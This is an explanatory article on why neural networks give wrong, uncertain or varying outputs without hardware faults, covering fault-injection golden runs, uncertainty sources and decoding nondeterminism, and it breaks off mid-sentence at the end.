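# Uncertain outputs from fault-free neural networks, and what they do to safety claims

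## What does it mean for a neural network to run without a fault?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a camera image or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, are set by a training procedure rather than written by hand. The procedure adjusts them over many examples until the outputs mostly match the right answers. Neural networks now detect pedestrians for cars, analyze medical scans and write computer code. Anyone who builds one into a machine that can hurt people has to argue that the machine is safe.

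Part of that argument concerns the hardware. Chips age, and a stray particle can flip a bit in memory, so engineers check whether the computation comes out as designed. But a computation can come out as designed and still give the wrong answer. In ordinary software the cause is usually a bug that a programmer can find and repair, but a trained network may have no faulty line of code. Its weights are the ones that training produced, and they give the wrong result for some images. When this happens on working hardware, with a sound input and no attacker involved, the wrong output is called an intrinsic error.

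### From an input to a confidence score

An image classification network typically has two parts, which *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) calls the feature extractor and the classifier. The feature extractor reduces the pixels to a list of numbers that describe the image. The classifier turns that list into one raw score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

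Logits can be any size, positive or negative, which makes them awkward to read. A last step, softmax, converts them into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_k))

Here z_i is the logit of class i, k is the number of classes, and p_i is the confidence score.

Suppose a street camera's network has three classes, and for one image the logits are 3.0 for pedestrian, 2.5 for cyclist and 0.5 for signpost. The exponentials are 20.1, 12.2 and 1.6. Dividing each by their sum, 33.9, gives confidence scores of 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. The network outputs "pedestrian", the class with the highest score. The margin, the gap between the two highest scores, is 0.23. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) instead uses the gap between the logarithms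 of the two scores, which here is 0.5, the same as the gap between the logits.

The margin determines how large a disturbance must be to change the prediction. If a disturbance lowers the pedestrian logit by 0.3 and raises the cyclist logit by 0.3, the scores become 0.45 and 0.50, and the output changes to "cyclist". With logits of 8.0 and 2.5, the same disturbance would not visibly change the output.

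Softmax guarantees only that the network's confidence scores add up to 1, not that each score is the probability of being right. Whether outputs scored 0.59 are right 59% of the time is a question of calibration, which has to be measured. The scores also cover only the classes on the list. If a horse appears in the input, softmax will still divide the full 1.0 among pedestrian, cyclist and signpost.

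Language models work the same way at each step, with tokens (words or pieces of words) as the classes, but they have many more classes to choose from. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. Under greedy decoding, the model always outputs the token with the highest score. That token is then added to the input for the next step, so one changed token can alter all the text after it.

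### The golden run

Reliability engineers study hardware faults by causing them on purpose, a method known as fault injection. They need something to compare the damaged network with, and for this they use the golden run, an execution of the same network with no fault in it. The procedure in Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, is typical:

1. Run the intact network on every test input and store the outputs. These are the golden predictions.
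2. Take one entry from a list of possible faults and insert it, for instance by holding one bit of one weight at 0.
3. Run the damaged network on the same inputs.
4. Compare each output with the golden prediction for that input and log the differences.
5. Remove the fault and go on to the next entry.

Ruospo and colleagues call a fault "masked" if the comparison shows no difference. They call it "safe" if the top class stays the same and its confidence score moves by less than 5%, and "unsafe" if the score moves further or the top class changes. In the street-camera example, a fault that shifts the two leading logits by 0.05 each takes the pedestrian score from 0.59 to 0.57, which counts as safe. The swap to "cyclist" counts as unsafe. For a network that finds several objects in one picture, they also compare the number of objects, their labels and the position of the top-ranked one. A change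 that raises no alarm is a silent data corruption, which Angione, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Special Session* as an error that the processor's own error reporting does not catch.

In this scheme, a fault can count as "safe" even when the network's prediction is wrong. If the golden prediction was "signpost" and a person was standing there, a fault that leaves "signpost" in place is classed as masked or safe, although the output still omits the person.

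The comparison rests on assumptions that fault studies usually state in one sentence without further discussion. *TensorFI* (2020), which describes a widely used injection tool, assumes that the inputs are correct and the model is free of faults, since otherwise a golden run could not serve as the reference. The network must also be repeatable. If it can give two different outputs without a fault, a difference in step 4 can't be attributed to the fault. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, therefore use greedy decoding instead of the random sampling that language models normally use to choose words. Yamamoto and Matsuura tested repeatability directly by running their two passes without a flipped bit, and got identical outputs every time.

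### The golden prediction and the truth

Golden predictions, the ones a network makes without faults, can be wrong. Ruospo and colleagues write in their introduction that AI models "are never 100% accurate, even in fault-free scenarios", and Angione and colleagues, a group with several of the same authors, repeat the sentence almost word for word. Neither article gives a measurement to support it. The claim is hard to dispute for the open-ended inputs of a street or a hospital, although a network can get every item of a finite test set right. Baselines in the fault studies also support it. The two traffic-sign networks in *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (Beyer, Morozov and colleagues, 2020) are about 96% accurate on 12,630 test images, so each misreads about 500 signs before anyone inserts a fault. Even on handwritten digits, an easy task, the demonstration network of Cano-Páez and colleagues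 misreads about one in a hundred.

So every injection involves the ground truth, the golden prediction and the faulty output. The table sorts the possible outcomes for a classifier, using invented counts for 1,000 images. The intact network classifies 960 of them correctly.

| | Faulty output same as golden | Faulty output different from golden |
|---|---|---|
| **Golden prediction right** | Right both times: 950 images | The fault turns a right answer wrong: 10 images |
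| **Golden prediction wrong** | The intrinsic error stays: 38 images | The fault swaps one wrong answer for another (1 image) or happens to correct it (1 image) |

A flipped bit can correct a wrong answer because it changes the network's scores regardless of which class is right. If the intact network scores "cyclist" slightly above "pedestrian" and the person is on foot, a small change can put the right class on top. This isn't a repair, since the same flip may cause an error on the next image, but a comparison with the fault-free golden run records the corrected answer as a corruption.

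The accuracy a study reports depends on which cells of the table it counts. The damaged network in the table agrees with the golden run on 98.8% of images but classifies 95.1% correctly. Beyer and colleagues had no test labels for the ImageNet photos, so they scored 5,000 images against the golden run. They did the same in one experiment on traffic signs, and noted that the accuracies were higher than those scored against the truth. The accuracies had to be higher, because an undamaged network agrees with itself 100% of the time, so its intrinsic errors aren't counted.

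Other studies drop the lower row. Cano-Páez and colleagues keep only inputs that the intact network classifies correctly, and *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025), on detecting anomalies in satellites, also computes its corruption rate over such inputs. In the table, that gives 10 out of 960. This is a sound way to isolate the harm a fault does, but it doesn't estimate how often the deployed network will be wrong. Chai and colleagues count any token that differs from the fault-free text as a silent data corruption, whether or not it is correct. Counting that way would give 12 in 1,000.

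*Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022) keeps the intrinsic errors visible by reporting both the "standard accuracy" of the fault-free network and its accuracy given that a fault has occurred. Here those would be 96.0% and 95.1%. The 0.9-point drop is a net figure, because the fault makes ten correct outputs wrong and one wrong output correct. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for fault analysis and alleviation in accelerator systems* (2021) reports accuracy and consistency with the fault-free output separately, which comes closest to keeping all four cells.

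### Wrong, unsure and changeable

Serban, in *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty*, uses "inherent uncertainty" for every kind of uncertainty that a machine-learning component brings into a system. One label may be enough for an architect deciding how much uncertainty a design can tolerate, but it is too broad for measurement, because a network can be wrong, unsure or changeable, and any of these can occur without the others.

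An output is wrong when it doesn't match the ground truth, so detecting an error requires a correct label, which is available in a test set but not in a moving car. Uncertainty is visible in the scores of a single output, as low confidence or a small margin. A network may give "pedestrian" a score of 0.59 and be right, or give "signpost" 0.98 and be wrong. Nondeterminism means that the same network produces different outputs for the same input, so detecting it requires running the input more than once. Neither uncertainty nor nondeterminism is enough to establish whether an output is correct.

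Servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. Yamamoto and Matsuura found that, with no flipped bit anywhere, a change of batch altered the output of an 8-billion-parameter language model on 11% of programming problems and 17% of requests it was supposed to refuse. None of those outputs became wrong. On a set of harder multiple-choice questions, the same kind of change made 1.5% of the answers wrong. The model had answered these questions correctly before the change, so the comparison could hardly detect wrong answers becoming right.

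This also qualifies the table. A classifier has only one right label, so any departure from a correct golden prediction is an error, but a program or paragraph can differ from the golden text and be just as good. In the same study's fault experiments, a small margin was the better predictor, on most tasks, of which outputs would change. Mistakes among 16 sampled answers to the same question were the better predictor of which outputs would become wrong.

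### What counts as nominal conditions

Engineers call conditions nominal when everything is operating as planned. The fault literature also uses the word for the network in a golden run, the fault-free run that serves as a reference. For example, the tool in *SpikeFI* (2024) first runs the "nominal network" to record its "golden outputs". For a deployed network, nominal conditions mean working hardware, uncorrupted inputs of the intended kind, and no attacker.

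Inputs "of the intended kind" include rare and difficult ones. The intended kind depends on the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. If that domain is city streets by day, a man pushing a wardrobe on a trolley is a nominal input, even if the training images contained few or no such men. A test picture of several overlapping horses, used by Ruospo and colleagues, is also nominal, although they describe the scene as challenging even for human observers. If a supplier could declare any unusual pedestrian abnormal after an accident, it could avoid ever reporting an intrinsic error.

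Fault-free operation excludes attacks, broken sensors and hardware faults. The classification depends on the cause of a problem rather than its appearance. Rain in the picture is nominal if the domain includes rain, but a cracked lens that blurs the picture just as much is a broken sensor. An odd pattern on a jacket is nominal unless someone designed it to fool the network, which makes it an attack. Radiation is expected in orbit, but a bit flip it causes is still a hardware fault. Rounding, however, is part of the design, since engineers often store weights at reduced precision to save memory. The small digit-reading network in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) has an accuracy of 96.9% after that step, and its remaining errors are intrinsic.

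### Safety claims, and three meanings of confidence

Serban defines safety as the ability of a system to avoid unintended and harmful behaviour while it operates. Safety is a property of the whole system, and the network is one component of that system. A safety claim is a statement that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. A safety case is the structured argument and evidence supporting such a claim.

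The operator of a delivery robot on a university campus might claim that on footpaths in daylight, at no more than 6 km/h, the robot will injure a pedestrian less than once in ten million kilometres. The safety case breaks this into smaller claims, each with its own evidence: the robot can stop within one metre (brake tests), the camera network finds people at five metres (tests on labelled images), and bit flips seldom disturb the network (fault injection). If the engineers scored the fault injection against golden predictions, which are the intact network's own outputs, their evidence supports the claim that a damaged network will mostly output what the intact one would have. It doesn't cover people whom the intact network misses, so only the image tests address those cases. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) is a published example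 of work on the hardware-fault part of a safety case; for faults in stored weights, it reports tests of 500 fault configurations on 1,000 images each.

Such documents often use "confidence" with different meanings. The confidence score is the number between 0 and 1 that the network assigns to one output. A system can act on this score immediately. Serban suggests that it might reject a prediction, or delay a decision, until the score is high enough.

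A confidence level belongs to statistics and describes an estimate made from a sample. Ruospo and colleagues use both terms in the same article. One layer of their digit-reading network has 205,520,896 possible faults, far too many to try, so they drew a random sample of size

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)))

where N is the number of possible faults, e the margin of error (0.01), t the constant for a 95% confidence level (1.96) and p the assumed share of harmful faults (0.5, the most cautious choice). The result is 9,604. If many teams repeated the draw, about 95% of them would get an estimate within one percentage point of the true share. That assurance covers the drawing of faults only. The images were 37 digits for this network and seven pictures for the object detector, and the 95% does not extend to other images.

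Assurance confidence is a judgement of how strongly the evidence in an argument justifies belief in the safety claim, and the network does not compute it. The campus robot's network might attach a score of 0.99 to nearly every output, and its test accuracy might be reported at a 95% confidence level, but a careful reviewer could still have little assurance confidence after learning that all the test images were taken in July.

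## Why is a trained network sometimes wrong or unsure when nothing is broken?

Training fits a network to a finite set of examples, which doesn't guarantee the right answer on new inputs. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call the sources of uncertainty "entangled". The training set may be incomplete or incorrect, the search for weights is partly random, and nobody can fully predict how well the trained network will work on new data. Engineers still try to separate the sources because the remedies differ. For example, more labelled images help a network recognise unusual pedestrians, but don't help it detect a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

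### Inputs that do not settle the answer

In a camera whose 1,920 columns of pixels cover 60 degrees, a person 1.7 metres tall is roughly 30 pixels high at a distance of 100 metres and about 15 at 200. Dusk, motion blur or a parked car removes more detail. With little enough detail, the same pattern of pixels could come from a pedestrian or a signpost.

Suppose 100 street scenes produce the same small dark smudge, and the smudge is a pedestrian in 70 of them and a signpost in 30. The network receives the same input each time, so it gives the same output. "Pedestrian" is the best choice, but it is wrong in 30 scenes. Statisticians call the lowest achievable error rate the Bayes error. For an input x it equals 1 − max p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the true probability of class y given that input. A well-calibrated network would be unsure here, giving "pedestrian" a score of 0.70, because the input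 is ambiguous.

Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, attribute a self-driving car's lack of information to random events, the limits of its sensors, and the behaviour of other people. Other people's behaviour matters when a network predicts what will happen next. A photograph of a woman at the kerb doesn't show whether she is about to cross. The Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation* gives the example of a household's electricity use over the next hour, which also depends on decisions that past consumption reflects only indirectly.

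More training data can't lower the Bayes error. A different input can, such as a second camera or the next frame of the video.

### Disputed and wrong labels

People usually supply the labels, and they don't always agree. The ImageNet-ReaL project asked several annotators about each test image in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used in many of the experiments below. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) uses the spread of those answers to measure how ambiguous an image is. The Lamarr Institute notes that medical experts may disagree about where diseased tissue ends.

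Ordinary training data hide disagreement among annotators. If three of five annotators choose "cyclist" and two choose "pedestrian", the label typically becomes "cyclist" with probability 1. Aravantinos and Schlicht point out that such labels push networks towards overconfidence, because training rewards any increase in the score towards 1.

Labels can also be wrong. Scattered mistakes mostly make the network less confident, but a consistent mistake teaches it a false rule. If the annotators label every person on an electric scooter as a pedestrian, the network will learn to do the same and will predict that those people move at walking pace. A test set labelled by the same annotators won't reveal the problem. Scattered mistakes in a test set make the network look worse than it is, because they count correct outputs as errors. A network that was right every time would score only 97% on a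 set with 3% wrong labels.

### Too few examples of rare cases

Training reduces the average error over all examples, and a rare case hardly affects that average. If 20 of 100,000 training images show a person pushing a wheelchair, a network that gets all 20 wrong loses only 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. Its output for the next such image depends mostly on which familiar objects the scene resembles. The Lamarr Institute's example of a rare case is a pedestrian in a lion costume, whom a car might encounter during carnival.

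Training on more examples of the rare case reduces this kind of error, but someone first has to know that the case exists. Rueß and Burton call streets an "open context", an environment that no specification can fully describe and that changes over time.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2019), a widely used survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, illustrates confident errors with two test images. The network EfficientNet misclassified one as a typewriter keyboard, with a score of 83%, and the other as a stone wall, with a score of 88%.

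### Models too simple for the task

Some models can't represent the right answer however many examples they get. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. If y = x² and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best least-squares line is flat at 1/3. It is too low by 2/3 at both ends and too high by 1/3 in the middle, and more data wouldn't remove these errors.

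Modern networks are far more flexible than a line, but engineers shrink them to fit the chips in vehicles and cameras. They may shrink the images too. Cutting an image to a quarter of its width and height reduces the 30-pixel person to about 8 pixels. The camera recorded enough detail to recognize the person, but the resizing removes it before the image reaches the network.

*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) gives the textbook division of a model's error on new data into bias, variance and irreducible error. Bias comes from a model too simple for the task, variance comes from the particular training sample, and irreducible error doesn't depend on the model. More data lowers the variance. A more complex model lowers the bias but raises the variance, so developers look for a balance.

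### Equally accurate networks that disagree

Even with good labels, plenty of data and a flexible model, the training data may not fully determine the network's behaviour. Many different sets of weights can fit the examples equally well and still give different outputs on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), which calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the training domain.

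The paper explains the idea with a simple model of an epidemic, which has two unknowns: the rate β at which an infected person infects others, and the number of days D that person stays infectious. In the first weeks, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D. Two invented pairs of values, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2, both give a rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early case counts equally well. But the first pair leads to a peak with 30% of the population infectious at once, and the second to a peak below 5%. A forecaster who fits the early data by computer gets one pair or the other, depending on where the search starts.

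Training also involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the images, and a number called the seed fixes them. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet and changed only the seed. They did the same with 30 copies of a larger network called BiT. They compared the copies on ordinary test images and on "stress tests", which included artificially degraded photographs and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

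On the ordinary images, the ResNet-50 copies were almost equally accurate, averaging about 76% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated images, the average fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A developer who chose a copy by its ordinary test accuracy would not have known how well it handled pixelated images.

The average accuracy also hides differences on individual images. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary test images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. They agreed on the other 84% of the ordinary images, but each was right on only 76%. They therefore gave the same wrong answer on at least 8% of the ordinary images, and retraining with another seed would not have exposed those errors.

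The study found similar effects outside everyday photographs. Networks that detect eye disease in retina scans differed more from one another on scans from a type of camera not represented in the training data. Copies of the language model BERT differed in how strongly they relied on gender stereotypes. These networks are old, but the mechanism depends on the training procedure, and researchers still find it in recent experiments.

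Newer work often measures disagreement on one input at a time. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses the pairwise disagreement, which is the share of model pairs that give different labels for input x:

pd(x) = (number of ordered pairs that disagree) / (M(M − 1))

Here M is the number of models. If seven of ten networks output "pedestrian" and three output "cyclist", then 2 × 7 × 3 = 42 of the 90 ordered pairs disagree, so pd(x) is 42/90, or about 0.47. A high value may mean that the input is difficult, since even good models differ on it.

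*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares how different sources of randomness in training contribute to the Rashomon effect, the disagreement among equally accurate models. The initial weights caused most of the pairwise disagreement, more than the order of the data or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. In some experiments, ambiguity reached about 50% among models of similar accuracy. Ambiguity usually means the share of inputs on which at least one model in the set disagrees with a reference model. It therefore grows as the set gets larger, and 50% doesn't mean that two given models disagree on half the inputs.

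*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) concludes that in medicine, the random seed determines the prediction for some patients. It also cites a theoretical result that two independently trained networks should disagree about as often as a single network is wrong, provided that the set of networks is well calibrated. If that held exactly, engineers could use the disagreement rate to estimate the error rate without labels. In the ResNet-50 experiment, the disagreement rate was 16% and the error rate was 24%, so the estimate would have been too low by a third.

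Disagreement also matters when a company updates its product. Industry calls the resulting changes in predictions "churn", and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that churn can disrupt software that relies on a network's outputs even when accuracy stays the same. An update to a car's network could leave the number of missed pedestrians unchanged but change which pedestrians it misses. These changes come from new weights, not from the nondeterminism that rounding or sampling can cause.

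### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers commonly sort these sources into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much training data there is, because the input does not contain enough information to determine the answer, as with the smudge that may be a pedestrian or a signpost. Epistemic uncertainty, as with the lion costume, comes from limited data or an imperfect model, and more knowledge could reduce it.

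The source of the uncertainty matters most when a system can do something other than accept the network's output. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) compares a clearly visible but unfamiliar object with one covered by something else. A human could probably name the unfamiliar object, so the system should ask. A human can't help with the covered object either, so the system should take another picture. If the system has to decide immediately using only the information it has, the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* acknowledges.

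To put numbers on the two kinds, researchers use entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

H(p) = −(p_1 log₂ p_1 + p_2 log₂ p_2 + … + p_k log₂ p_k)

With two classes the entropy runs from 0 bits, when one class has probability 1, to 1 bit, when each has 0.5. The calculation needs several plausible models, for example copies of a network trained with different seeds. For one input, it averages their probabilities and splits the entropy of that average into two parts:

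entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the single predictions + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy represents the aleatoric part, because it measures how uncertain each model's prediction is on its own. The mutual information represents the epistemic part, because it measures how much the models' predictions differ. In practice, researchers compute the mutual information by subtracting the average entropy from the total.

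Suppose two models each give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 and "signpost" a probability of 0.5. Their average is the same, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0 and the whole bit is aleatoric. Now suppose one model gives "pedestrian" a probability of 1 and the other gives "signpost" a probability of 1. The average and its entropy are unchanged, but each model's own entropy is 0, so the whole bit is epistemic. The table also includes a mixed case and a shared error.

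| "Pedestrian" probability, models A and B | Total | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0 and 0, although a pedestrian is there | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the dangerous one. Both models are certain and both are wrong, so the formula gives no uncertainty of either kind.

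### Can the two kinds be separated?

Researchers disagree about how to define uncertainty. *Sources of Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2023), written from a statistician's point of view, says that they often define neither uncertainty nor its causes clearly. Kirchhof and colleagues collect seven conflicting schools of thought and apply some of them to a case where only two models remain plausible and they make contradictory predictions with complete certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum here if it means disagreement between the plausible models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models still plausible. A third school measures how far the input lies from the training data, which cannot be determined from the two predictions alone.

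There is a similar dispute about the error of the straight line fitted to curved data. More data cannot remove this error, so those who take the type of model as given call it aleatoric. Others call it reducible, and therefore not aleatoric, because the engineer could choose a better model. A team that labels the error "irreducible" may never try one.

A second criticism is that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates can rise and fall together so closely that an engineer can't use them to decide whether to ask a human or take another picture. Mucsányi and colleagues, including Kirchhof, reimplemented 19 methods of estimating uncertainty and tested them on ImageNet. Twelve of these methods produce a range of plausible predictions for each image, so the entropy formula can be applied to them. For all twelve, the two estimates had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means that both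 put the images in exactly the same order. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) found the same pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for one of its models.

De Jong and colleagues reply that a high correlation doesn't prove failure. Ambiguous images may also be rare in the training data, in which case both uncertainties really are high for the same images, and accurate estimates would have to be correlated too. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument, putting the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet at 0.45 or less, well below 0.78. They also found a pair of estimators, one for each kind of uncertainty, with a correlation of only 0.15. But the 0.45 figure itself relies on estimates of epistemic uncertainty, so it can't fully settle the matter.

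A better test changes one kind of uncertainty and checks whether the estimate of the other stays the same. De Jong and colleagues first trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the available data. More data should lower the epistemic estimate without changing the aleatoric one. In a second experiment, they replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones, which should raise only the aleatoric estimate.

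No method passed completely. The aleatoric estimates usually rose as the training set grew, although the images were no more ambiguous. With the entropy formula, the epistemic estimate stayed fairly steady when the labels got noisier, while a rival method wrongly raised both estimates. The best result came from several networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, where the epistemic estimate behaved as it should but the aleatoric one still failed. The reply's results therefore support only the epistemic half of the split, under favourable conditions.

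*HybridFlow* (2025), which estimates the two kinds of uncertainty with separate parts of one model, reports weaker correlations between them than two standard methods do on three datasets with numerical outputs. But a correlation, high or low, doesn't prove whether a method has separated the two kinds, so this method would still need to pass the two experiments.

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are still useful for planning safety work, since they prompt a team to ask whether more data would help. An epistemic estimate of 0.53 bits is weak evidence because it shows only that some models disagreed, and the team still has to find out why.

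### Model fit, data quality and scope compliance

Kläs and Vollmer proposed a more practical classification in 2018, based on what developers can test. Kläs describes its three classes as layers of an onion, with model fit at the core. Model fit covers the error that remains when the network works on good data of the kind it was built for. Data quality covers the additional uncertainty from poor inputs, such as dark or unfocused images. Scope compliance covers the possibility that the network is working outside the conditions for which its developers trained and tested it.

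Suppose a traffic-sign network misreads 0.5% of clear test images and 2.5% of images taken at dusk. The model-fit layer accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the dusk error, and the data-quality layer adds the other 2. If the car then drives from Germany to a country with different signs, neither error rate applies. The scope can also change within Germany. Kläs counts more than 40 German traffic signs that the authorities introduced, changed or withdrew in 2017.

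Each class needs a different check. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) builds these checks into an "uncertainty wrapper", a program around the network. Ordinary tests supply the model-fit figure before deployment. While the car drives, one part of the wrapper rates the quality of the current input, and another checks, for instance by GPS, whether the car is still in the intended area. The wrapper combines these two results into one estimate for the current situation.

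The next table sorts the sources by both schemes. Kläs discusses only some of the sources by name, and the other entries follow from his definitions.

| Source | Usual label | Class | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, distance, blur | Aleatoric | Data quality | A better or additional input |
| Disputed labels | Aleatoric | Model fit | Clearer labelling rules, if the dispute is about the rules |
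| Wrong labels | Depends on the mistake | Model fit | Relabelling |
| Rare cases | Epistemic | Model fit if the test set covers them, otherwise scope compliance | Targeted collection of examples |
| Model too simple | Disputed | Model fit | A more flexible model |
| Underspecification | Epistemic | Model fit | Stress tests and further requirements on the network |

Other schemes divide the sources of uncertainty differently. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) treats classification as a kind of measurement and distinguishes five sources, namely training data, class assignment, choice of model, model parameters and new input data.

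Two of the onion layers, data quality and scope compliance, cover both nominal and non-nominal conditions. Dusk and a damaged lens both reduce data quality, but dusk is nominal for a car meant to drive at dusk, while a damaged lens is a broken sensor. A network meant for German roads is outside its operational design domain on American roads, so its mistakes there are not intrinsic errors. Scope compliance still affects nominal operation when the test set doesn't represent the intended domain. The campus robot, tested only on July images, may be within its domain in January, but nobody has measured its error rate on snow.

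Underspecification is the hardest cause to categorize. It belongs under model fit, but model fit is usually measured by average error on test data, which is nearly the same for equally accurate networks. The 50 ResNet-50 copies would all have scored nearly the same on model fit, even though any two disagreed on about one ordinary image in six.

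## Why can the same network answer the same input differently?

Two networks trained with different seeds sometimes disagree because their weights differ, but a single network whose weights never change can also give different answers to the same input. Developers often want this, so they let a language model choose its words partly at random. It also happens unintentionally because computers round their sums.

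### Deliberate randomness

Most chatbots don't use greedy decoding. They draw the next token at random, using the confidence scores as the odds. A setting called temperature changes those odds before the draw. The software divides every logit by the temperature T, so the softmax formula becomes

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + … + exp(z_k / T))

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the unfinished sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" as an example. Suppose only three tokens could follow, with logits of 2.0 for "eggs", 1.5 for "butter" and 0 for "salt".

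| Temperature | "eggs" | "butter" | "salt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A high temperature makes the probabilities of the possible next tokens more equal, while a low one shifts probability towards the most likely token. The formula divides by the temperature, so it can't be used at 0, and software treats that setting as greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

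To make the draw, the software generates a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.57 gives "eggs", one from 0.57 to 0.92 gives "butter", and anything higher gives "salt". The numbers look random, but a seed determines the whole series, so the same seed should lead to the same text. Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k tokens with the highest scores, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose scores add up to more than p. With p = 0.9, top-p sampling keeps "eggs" and "butter" and removes "salt".

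Sampling has practical benefits. Greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text. On reasoning problems, a system can sample several solutions and take the most common answer, which Joshi and colleagues note is often more accurate than a single greedy attempt. Some reasoning models don't accept temperature 0, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes random sampling but not all variation in the output. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) sent identical prompts repeatedly to two models. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. At temperature 0, the number of distinct answers was still about 24% of the number of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. Even a perfectly repeatable model produces one distinct answer, so these shares can't reach zero. Anthropic warns users in its documentation,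 quoted in *GYROval* (2026), that identical inputs may produce different outputs at temperature 0.

### Why the order of additions matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. For example, a computer might use a three-digit format to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, whose exact sum is 101.2. If it adds them from left to right, each step gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, so the result is 100. If it adds the first two numbers and the last two separately, it gets 100 and 0.8. Their sum is 100.8, which rounds to 101. The grouping of the additions can therefore change the result even when the computer follows the format's rules.

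Language models often run in a format called BF16, which is coarser than this example. The next number after 1 in BF16 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum is just large enough to round the result up to 1.0078. If the 1 is added first or second, each small number is rounded away and the result is 1. In FP32, which uses 32 bits per number instead of 16, both orders give the same result for these numbers, but other sums can still differ in the last digit. FP16 also has 16 bits but uses more of them for digits than BF16.

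A neural network adds up long lists of floating-point numbers in every layer. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab took eight such numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

### From server load to a different answer

Something has to change the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab rejects a common explanation, thread timing, as the main cause. Under that explanation, a graphics processor (GPU) divides its work among many cores, and each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on which core finishes first. This operation is called an atomic add, and the forward pass of a language model (the computation from input to scores) typically doesn't contain one. The company also multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000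 times and got exactly the same bits each time.

One of the passages it quotes as an example of the mistaken explanation also appears in the paper by Yuan and colleagues. The disagreement doesn't affect that paper's measurements, because they compare different hardware and batch sizes, which change the order of additions whether or not thread timing does.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested several families of models and found that repeated runs matched bit for bit when the GPU model, software, number format and batch size were fixed, even on different cards of the same GPU model. The exception was a routine for some models whose weights had been compressed to whole numbers. That routine used atomic adds, and its results changed from run to run.

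The main cause, according to Thinking Machines Lab, is the number of requests that a server is handling. The chain has several links:

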